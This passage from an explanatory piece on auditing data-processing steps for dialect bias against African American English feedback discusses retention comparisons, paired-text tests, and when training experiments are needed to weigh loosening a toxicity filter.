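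A warning sign doesn't prove dialect bias. If complaints lose their urgency in both varieties, for example, the rewriter may not affect AAE speakers more than anyone else, although it still removes information the team needs.

### When an audit needs a training experiment

Comparing retention rates and reading the discarded messages can show that a step wrongly removed more of one group's feedback. A paired-text test can show that the wording caused the difference, provided the two versions differ only in dialect. These checks don't measure the effect on the finished model, which could be negligible if the filter deleted 50 complaints about a fault that thousands of other people also reported, or large if it deleted the only three complaints about a dangerous dose.

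Tests on finished models can't settle this either. Yang acknowledges that such tests can't identify the point in training at which dialect gaps arise.

A team can make many repairs without first testing how they affect a trained model. If a rewriting tool turns "It been wrong" into "It was wrong", the team can easily restore the original. Loosening a toxicity filter is a harder decision, because it would bring back abuse and spam along with complaints written in AAE. To find out whether the benefit outweighs the harm, the team has to train a model on each version of the data and ask AAE speakers to rate the answers.
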